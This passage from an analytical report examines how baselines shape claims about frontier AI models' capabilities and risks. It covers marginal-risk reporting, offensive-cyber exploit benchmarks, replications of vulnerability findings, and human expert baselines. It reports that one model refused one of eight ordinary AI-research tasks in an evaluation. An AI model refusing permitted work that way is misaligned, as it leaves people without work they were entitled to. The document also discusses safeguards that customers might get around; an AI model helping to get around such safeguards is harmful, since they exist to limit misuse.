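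*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers specify which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it reaches that point. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. A limit on the total risk would work better than a review, but few companies have come close to setting one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

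A post-AI baseline rises with every release that improves on the best public model, whereas regulators lower carbon baselines over time. As the post-AI baseline rises, a claim of novelty becomes harder to support and a safety test becomes easier to pass.

### When a rival's model is a poor excuse

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a competitor must show that the competitor's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker and that relaxing its own would not noticeably raise the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, all three are hard to show. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model, may rely on the rival's exaggerated publicity and can't see safeguards that operate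 behind the scenes. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival is careless.

Even a correct assessment of the rival's model would not be enough. For the total risk of misuse to stay the same, Williams and colleagues argue, at least three conditions have to hold:

- **Awareness.** Bad actors must know that the rival's model can help them. Many may simply use the best-known model, so weakening the safeguards on that one would give them help they would not have found elsewhere.
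- **Low switching costs.** They must be able to move to the rival's model easily. This is usually true of paid chatbots, but a large open-weight model needs hardware and some technical skill.
- **No complementarity.** Using both models together must give them no more than using one. The researchers consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. One might plan an operation well and another might write better code.

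In the software example, suppose two unprotected models each succeed 50% of the time but fail on partly different faults. Someone who can try both and recognise a correct repair might succeed 65% of the time. The second model would then add 15 percentage points, even though the two models have the same success rate.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw exposes more people to it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

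Williams and colleagues also fear a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's framework addresses this objection. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after "rigorously" confirming what the other developer has done and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

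These conditions help, but staying slightly ahead of the worst company is a weak commitment. Suppose two companies' safeguards each block 90% of dangerous requests, and a third company releases a model that blocks 40%. If the first two drop to 41%, both are still more protective than the third, but the average across all three has fallen from 73% to 41%. OpenAI's limit on increases in overall risk ought to prevent such a large drop, but that depends on who measures the risk, and OpenAI currently measures it itself.

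### How the baseline changes an estimate of harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much extra cybercrime a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it through a paid service. They start from the harm that cybercrime would do without AI, about $500 billion a year, and divide it among ten types of attack. For each type, they assume how many more attacks the model would cause and how often those would succeed. The result is $67.9 billion a year in additional harm. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method.

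The estimate is proportional to the starting figure, which is very uncertain. If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, the model adds $13.6 billion, and if it costs $1 trillion, the model adds $135.8 billion. If the starting figure is only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, the model adds about $2.3 billion. All three results exceed the $1 billion a year that the researchers use as a reference point, so their conclusion that open access would be too risky holds for each of these starting figures.

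The choice of comparison model also changes the estimate. The researchers' method gives $55.9 billion for a model at the level of GPT-5.5. If everyone already had access to such a model, one like Mythos Preview would add the remaining $12 billion, less than a fifth of the original estimate. This subtraction assumes that criminals would otherwise use the weaker model for the same attacks, so it depends on the awareness and switching conditions above.

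The estimate also counts only additional attacks. For ransomware against large companies, the researchers assume 50,000 attacks a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each. The model leads to 5,000 more attacks, 60% of which succeed, adding $12 billion of harm. But if existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose to 60%, they would cause another $20 billion of harm. A baseline therefore has to specify the outcomes of attacks that would have happened anyway.

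For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of progress and argue that the normal speed must be measured over a fixed period. If companies kept updating the period, progress could accelerate for years without looking unusual. By their figures, Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6 at about 54 points a year on an index of benchmark scores. That is 3.3 times the rate between two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, but only about 1.5 times the rate between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

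### A rule for choosing

The right baseline depends on the decision it is meant to inform:

1. **Advertising a capability as new.** Compare the model with the best public model that the intended users could get and afford on the date of the claim.
2. **Deciding whether a dangerous capability needs safeguards.** Compare it with today's tools without AI, and set a limit on the total gain.
3. **Deciding whether to repeat a full set of safety tests.** Compare it with the last model that went through the full set, even if the company has released others since. Small steps then can't postpone the tests forever.
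4. **Relaxing safeguards because of another company's model.** Compare it only with a model that people can already use, and provide evidence on awareness, switching costs and complementarity. The case is strongest for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it, and it does not extend to accidents or loss of control.

Whatever the decision, the company should publish the gain over no AI and the gain over the best public model together, with the date of each measurement. It should remeasure the gain over the best public model when a stronger one comes out. If the two gains would lead to different decisions about safeguards, the company should use the gain over no AI unless it can meet the conditions in the fourth rule.

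This will sometimes force a company to add safeguards to a model when a nearly as capable one without them is already public. That drawback seems worth accepting, because otherwise no company in the twelve-release example would have a reason to add safeguards. Under these rules, the company behind the twelfth release could advertise a two-point lead but would have to choose its safeguards based on the 24-point total.

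## Testing public models on the same task

A tester can compare a new model with the best public models by giving them all the same task. These tests cost little compared with training a model, but the tester's choices can move a public model's success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Much of the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, arose because testers made those choices differently.

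### The procedure

1. List the public models that the intended users could get on a stated date, with exact version names. Test several of them, because the best model for one task may be poor at a similar one.
2. Fix the task, the starting information and the definition of success before anyone sees a result. If the testers already know the answer, they should state how much of it they gave the public models.
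3. Give every model the same tools and budget. The budget can limit money, time, attempts or tokens, which are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.
4. Elicit each model seriously. People who know the model should adjust its prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, and spend the same number of hours on each model.
5. Run each model many times and report every run, because a few failures in a row can be bad luck.
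6. Count false alarms as well as hits. A search for software flaws should include code without any, because a model that flags everything never misses.

Elicitation can fail without the tester noticing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's filters blocked some test questions and sent others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so a tester who missed it would have published Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

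Copying a competitor's published score is not a substitute for rerunning the competitor's model on the same task. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic took competitors' scores in its June comparison table from the competitors' own reports. Those companies chose their own scaffolds and budgets.

### What repeated attempts add

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. (The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%.)

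Repeated attempts only work if a checker can recognise success. Without a checker, the user has to pick one of the ten answers at random, which brings the success rate back to 10%. Computer security has unusually good checkers. For example, a tester can see whether a program crashes or whether an attack copies a hidden file. Repeated attempts help much less with a task like planning a research programme, where judging ten proposals may take an expert longer than writing one.

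Giving both models the same number of attempts can also mean spending different amounts on them. If the public model costs a tenth as much per attempt, a fixed budget buys ten attempts with it for every one with the new model. If each of those ten attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, the baseline rises from 10% to 65%.

### Anthropic's own comparison

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its public model Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two succeeded.

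Anthropic then turned the exercise into a benchmark. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, with five trials for each group. In each trial the model had to pick a promising crash, write an exploit and use it to copy a secret file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials and gained partial control in another 29. Its success rate was 72.4%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes the card's charts.

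This comparison follows much of the procedure, since the models started from the same crashes and success was clearly defined. But both public models in it, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were Anthropic's own, so it measures a lead over the company's earlier models, which may differ from the lead over the best public model. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an attack can reach, and other defences a real attacker would face.

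Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two vulnerabilities, although *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described them as 181 usable attacks. *Firefox 147* reports that when Anthropic removed the crashes from those two vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4%. Its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore fell from about 72 percentage points to at most 4.4. Sonnet 4.6 did better on this second version of the test than on the first. Anthropic suspects that it had been wasting its effort on the two best vulnerabilities, which it could recognise but not exploit.

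A patient attacker might have obtained an exploit with Opus 4.6 despite its low success rate. Its two exploits cost about $2,000 each. If its attempts were independent, about 160 of them would give the same chance of success as one attempt with Mythos Preview. They were not independent, because Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. More attempts don't help with a vulnerability that a model has no chance of exploiting.

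Another Anthropic test shows that the gap between the models depends on whether the task is to find flaws or exploit them. Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic sells its models, so results like these also serve as publicity.

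### Three replications

Outsiders could not repeat most of Anthropic's searches. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of these, it published only cryptographic hashes, so that it could later prove it already had them. Outside testers had to work from the few patched examples, and three security firms tried public models on two of them, a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in another system, OpenBSD. Because the details of both were already public, each firm had to decide how much to tell the models.

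AISLE, which runs an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, gave the models the most help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, showed them only the function (a named block of code that does one job) that contained the flaw, explained what it did and often added a hint. Each model got a single question and no tools. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs only $0.11 per million tokens. One of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort calls these results an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search for the flaws themselves.

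Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five public models the whole file with a plain request to find the vulnerability, then repeated the test with only the flawed function. Each model got eight runs at each stage. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts made the task far easier by describing how the flaws worked.

The third test comes from Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc Security chose the right file, but the model decided how to split it into pieces. A separate copy of the model searched each piece and could read other files to check possible findings. Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each.

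| Test | What the public models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The flawed function, an explanation and often a hint | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models fully explained it |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function | The three closed models described it in 24 of 24 runs | 3 of 40 runs fully right |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model divided up itself | 6 of 6 runs found it | 3 of 6 runs found it, all with Opus 4.6 |
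| Semgrep, whole file | The right file | 2 of 40 runs named it first, with part of the mechanism | No run fully right, 1 of 40 partly right |

Hindsight explains much of this table but not all of it. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc Security's, although both firms had supplied the right file. The firms differed in how much searching a run involved. In Vidoc Security's FreeBSD test, the plan divided the file into 42 pieces, so a single run involved dozens of separate searches. The firms also judged success differently. Semgrep gave full marks for the OpenBSD flaw only if the model identified all three parts of it, while Vidoc Security accepted the same core vulnerability or an equivalent root cause.

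Semgrep's whole-file test gave the public models much less to work with than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which could run the program, test its guesses and use debugging tools. Anthropic also made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over different files. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw per run has about an 8% chance of finding it in eight runs, and would almost certainly find it in a thousand.

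Vidoc Security's title also claims more than its results support. Vidoc tested three other vulnerabilities or groups of vulnerabilities. Both models found the one in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run, but neither got further than a partial answer on FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, a security library.

False alarms are the weakest part of the case for the public models. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of AISLE's models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the repair. Fort then ran the vulnerable and repaired versions through seven models, most of them three times. Every run flagged the vulnerable version, but 13 of 19 runs also flagged the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, judged both versions correctly in every run.

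Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A repaired function probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code, so assume the model wrongly flags only 5% of the sound functions. It will still produce about 500 false alarms along with the one real flaw. Vidoc Security's table of results does not count false alarms. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes Anthropic for the same omission. Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model had flagged harmless code. False alarms are less of a problem for crashes, because an automatic detector can confirm a crash.

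All three firms sell tools built around AI models and concluded that such tools matter a great deal. Semgrep has also received a grant from OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity firms. These interests are less of a concern because each firm published prompts, transcripts or detailed scores along with its conclusions.

Fort's results are good evidence that cheap public models can recognise some of these flaws when someone points at them. They don't show that the same models would have found the flaws in a whole operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that people often cited AISLE's study as though it had shown this.

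### Finding flaws without help

None of the three replications tested an unaided search, because the testers always supplied at least the right file. A fair test would run Vidoc Security's method on every promising file in OpenBSD, without telling the model which one matters. This would be affordable, because Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file. At that rate, a thousand files would cost less than $30,000, compared with just under $20,000 for Anthropic's thousand runs. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

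The closest thing to an unaided comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had spent eight to ten months scanning the code with other AI tools, which led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then ran it on the same project. Curl's lead developer writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and dismissed the other three as false alarms. The lead developer, who uses such tools but was not selling one, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing".

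For curl, the right counterfactual is the set of tools its developers already had, because they wanted to know what Mythos Preview would add. It found one minor vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. This result is poor evidence of which model is better at finding flaws, because the earlier tools had already found the easy ones. To compare the models, a tester would have to run all of them on the same earlier version of curl.

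The Firefox results suggest the opposite. Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find 112 bugs in the browser, yet Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws. The two totals are a useful comparison of the models only if the searches cost about the same.

Spending also makes the industry-wide figures hard to interpret. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer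 false alarms and judged severity better.

Later, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested a Mythos model on a different kind of flaw, which lets one user of a web application reach another user's data. Mythos found 20 of the 144 known examples in the test code (13.9%), which put it 15th of 17 configurations. It did better on precision, with 80% of its reports correct. Claude Opus 5, a public model, found 38.2% of the flaws with a precision of 76.5%.

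That ranking also reflects differences in scaffolding and grading. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded Mythos with a different method from the one it used for the others. The scaffold could easily account for the gap. When Semgrep ran a single OpenAI model in three scaffolds, one of which Semgrep sells, the share of flaws the model found varied by a factor of 6.5.

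### Exploiting flaws

The evidence for a real advance is much stronger when the task is to write a working exploit. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, gives each model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The models also receive the patches, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can discover vulnerabilities. Programs grade every result. Anthropic ran its own models and sent the transcripts to the ExploitBench researchers, who verified them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Only one other model gained full control with any, and it did so with two, using its developer's own scaffold.

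That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and testing it cost far less than testing Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview's 122 attempts cost about $36,428 and GPT-5.5's 123 attempts cost about $3,075. With equal spending, GPT-5.5 could have made about twelve attempts for each one by Mythos Preview. If it had a 5% chance of success per attempt on some vulnerability, twelve attempts would raise that to 46%, but extra attempts wouldn't help on vulnerabilities where it had no chance. Only a rerun with equal spending could show which case is more common.

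ExploitGym, a university project with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is a broader test that covers 898 vulnerabilities. Each model gets two hours per task, with several defences switched off. Anthropic ran both Mythos Preview, which exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6, which did so in 15. Including successes through other vulnerabilities raises the totals to 226 and 36, and lowers the ratio between them from more than ten to about six.

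XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, compared six models on its private test of attacks on websites. It reported the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate), which can make a gap look larger. An increase in the success rate from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9. Epoch AI converted XBOW's results back to success rates but could not confirm further details of the test, so the results add little to the public benchmarks.

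The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does not sell models, runs the simulated 32-step attack on a company network described in the previous section. In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none. The difference in average steps completed was less dramatic, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Counting only completed attacks would have hidden the fact that Opus 4.6, a public model, could already get halfway.

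The six completions in ten attempts that Anterola and colleagues list came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in May. Both versions had the same name, which caused confusion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* compared GPT-5.5's two completions in ten with the older version's three. In the May results, the newer version had six and GPT-5.5 had three. Even that gap could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. More attempts would help, and so would larger token budgets, because the institute found that success kept rising with the number of tokens.

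Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Cloudflare, an internet company that received the model through Anthropic's partner programme, also found that other leading models in the same scaffold identified many of the same flaws but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack.

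A skilled person could sometimes do the parts of the task that a public model couldn't. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a researcher at the security firm used a public Claude Opus model to build a working exploit for an outdated version of Chrome. It took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of human help when the model got stuck. The baseline for an expert on this task was therefore already above zero, and a model like Mythos Preview would mainly save those 20 hours. A novice who couldn't have given that help might fail with the public model but succeed with one like Mythos Preview.

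### Later public models

Anthropic kept using the Firefox test, so later models can be compared with Mythos Preview on nearly the same task. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, which summarizes Anthropic's June report. The figures for the last three models come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Access | Trials with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|
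| Opus 4.6 | Public | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 72.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Public | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | Public, with safeguards | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Restricted | 98.0% |

Against Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's lead was almost 72 percentage points. Against Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, it would be 20.

The public model, Opus 5, had already caught up with Anthropic's restricted models at finding flaws. In a later version of the test on open-source programs, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. The restricted models were still better at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, Mythos 5 of 13 and Opus 5 of four.

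Opus 5's score on the Firefox test is a baseline only for people who can get it to write exploits. Its safeguards let ordinary customers search source code for flaws but are meant to block requests to write exploits. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says its performance on cybersecurity tasks is therefore nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. The baseline was about 8.8% for a customer who used only Fable 5.1 and couldn't get around the safeguards, and closer to 52.4% for a security firm that Anthropic had cleared to use Opus 5 for such work.

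## Comparing with skilled humans

A counterfactual baseline includes the performance of skilled people as well as public models. A claim that a model outperforms experts depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. In the software example, the specialists' 70% is a human baseline. Trials in which people use the new model measure its uplift and need a different design.

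### Building the baseline

A tester must first decide who counts as skilled. A "specialist" in repairing software could be anyone who has programmed for a living for five years, or the person who wrote the faulty program. Those two people may well differ more in how they perform than two models do.

The tester then needs to screen recruits, using different tasks from the ones in the baseline. The tester should set the pass mark before seeing the model's results and report how many people failed. If half the applicants fail, the baseline describes only the stronger half.

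Payment should reward effort, which is hard to arrange. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, timed software professionals and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. On hard tasks, these contractors could expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to the next task. METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task, yet the contractors' success rate fell to 50% at a task length of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that length artificially low. A developer who compared a model with those success rates would partly be comparing it with people who had guessed or given up.

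People should also have the tools they normally use, including any public model that specialists already work with. Testers often ban AI to measure unaided skill. This gives a pre-AI baseline, which is useful as long as the tester labels it as one. Testers also need to enforce the ban, which is why METR recorded contractors' screens and audio.

People should have the same time limit, instructions and scoring as the model. They also need some practice with the test software, because otherwise a short test partly measures how quickly they learn the interface. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

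The report should give the spread of results as well as the mean. If four out of five specialists succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers should state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

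Few benchmark reports give much detail about how they tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports in a widely shared toolkit for testing models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit, so readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

### The average, the best and the team

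Suppose 24 specialists attempt a task that a program marks out of 100. Their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them score between 40 and 60. The new model scores 62.

| Comparator | Expected score | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialist | 50 | +12 |
| Best of three specialists | 58.5 | +3.5 |
| Average specialist with a public model | 65 | −3 |
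| Best of all 24 | 69.5 | −7.5 |

The third score is an assumption, but the second and fourth follow from the bell curve. The more people a tester recruits, the higher the best score will tend to be, even if the recruits are no better on average. A claim that a model is "better than the best expert" therefore means little unless the developer says how many experts were tested.

Luck also contributes to the best score. If luck accounts for half of the variance in these scores, the person who scored 69.5 would average about 60 on similar tasks, slightly below the model. The best of 24 attempts is the right comparison if someone could commission 24 attempts and keep the best one, which requires a reliable way to score them. An employer who hires one specialist should expect a score of 50.

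The effect is larger when a task has only two outcomes. If each of 24 specialists has an independent 10% chance of repairing a fault, at least one of them would repair it 92% of the time. A model that succeeds 60% of the time is therefore six times as likely to succeed as the average specialist, but less likely than the group. At the earlier price of $1,400 per attempt, the group would cost $33,600. A large software company might pay that for an important repair, but a volunteer project could not, so the two have different baselines for the same fault.

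A team can do better than its best member if people contribute different knowledge. This matters a great deal in medicine.

### Doctors with and without references

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one language model play five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the favoured diagnosis and one who tracks the cost of tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and another model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers.

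The human baseline came from 21 generalist doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for the ban, since doctors could have looked up the published answers online, but it also took away tools that doctors use every day.

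On average, the doctors got 19.9% of their diagnoses right. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), said that MAI-DxO's rate of correct diagnoses was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. The same results support much smaller ratios.

| MAI-DxO at its most accurate (85.5%), compared with | Accuracy | Difference | Ratio |
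|---|---|---|---|
| Average generalist without references | 19.9% | +65.6 points | 4.3 |
| Best generalist without references | 41% | +44.5 points | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's o3 model without the scaffold | 78.6% | +6.9 points | 1.1 |

The AI systems attempted all 304 cases and tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw, so the table probably slightly understates their lead over the doctors.

The last row matters most for a claim of new capability. MAI-DxO ran on o3, which was already a public model, and o3 alone scored within seven points of it. The scaffold's effect on cost was clearer. Its standard configuration cut the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735 and raised accuracy slightly, to 81.9%.

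The doctors may also not have put their full effort into each case. They had no time limit, but Microsoft had asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study in which the doctors could consult reference materials. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives accuracy on the hard cases as 36% for the doctors and 83% for MAI-DxO. The AI's lead was still large, but the ratio of its accuracy to the doctors' had fallen from more than four to 2.3, almost entirely because the doctors scored higher.

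References are the obvious explanation for the doctors' extra 16 points, but comparing two separate publications can't prove this because other differences in the doctors or the conditions could also affect the score. The AI system changed too. Its best results now came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 instead of o3, and IT之家 reports that stronger underlying models accounted for much of the improvement, with the scaffold adding to it. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes one case in which the scaffold made the difference. The patient kept falling and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone investigated a nerve disorder, while MAI-DxO identified the patient's low fruit intake and previous stomach surgery and correctly diagnosed scurvy.

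Microsoft also added more typical cases from emergency departments, which addresses a limitation of the first study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases. That was 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy, so the doctors scored about 47%. MAI-DxO's lead therefore extends beyond rare diseases, although both sets of cases are simulations and neither shows whether patients would do better.

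In 2026, the human baseline still did not include specialists. A generalist who met one of the journal's cases in practice would normally refer the patient, and Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one physician or a hospital's whole team. That depends on where the patient is treated. In a remote clinic with no specialist to call, a generalist with references is a fair baseline. In a teaching hospital, the baseline is the team, which would probably score high on these cases given enough time, because each has a published final diagnosis that somebody eventually worked out. MAI-DxO's advantage there would have to be speed or cost.

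### Experts and models with the same assistant

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares how well models and human experts choose experiments in AI research. In each of its eight tasks, a person or a model describes experiments in words, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 runs them and reports the results. The agent is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. People and models get the same computing budget, 40 hours on one high-end chip. This design separates judgement about experiments from programming skill and avoids most of the mismatched conditions that weaken other human baselines.

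The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was also paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before starting.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task. At that rate, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert all 40. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a deliberately weak solution was only 1.14 times the experts'. It also refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data.

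The "best expert attempt" is the best of about three people, not the best of 24, because the 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each. In the bell-curve example, the expected best of three is 58.5 and the expected best of 24 is 69.5. However, the scoring favours the experts, because the model's figure averages six runs per task while the human figure keeps only the best run.

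The experts may also have needed more practice with the set-up. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the experts had left out details. But rejections used no computing time and became much less frequent as the experts went on, so they probably explain little of the gap.

The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which is a more serious limitation for a claim of novelty. By October 2026, an AI researcher would normally have had a public model to consult. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 on the same measure and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.60, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily with that of Opus 5.5. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, they could no longer distinguish it statistically from Opus 5.5, although it cost 42% more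 to run. The results are decent evidence that current models choose experiments more efficiently than unaided experts, but they provide little evidence about what Opus 5.5 added beyond the models researchers already had.

An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including wages. A classifier sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions.

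### What hired testers don't know

METR uses human baselines to measure the length of a task, paying people to complete it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The original study drew on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years' experience on average. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of the study said these baselines cost more than $150,000.

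The estimate of how long a task takes people depends on how their times are averaged and whether failed attempts are counted. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. METR (2026) estimates that switching to the ordinary mean would increase its task lengths by about 25%. Leaving out failed attempts makes a task look easier than it was, so a model that completes it gets too little credit. If three people finish in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, for example, the task counts as a two-hour task.

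The main objection is that a contractor who has never seen a program has to learn how it works before changing it, while a regular employee already knows. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of issues from METR's software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. Saying that a model that completed the task had done "half a day's work" would then be accurate for a contractor, but it would greatly overstate the time needed by the employee a company would actually ask.

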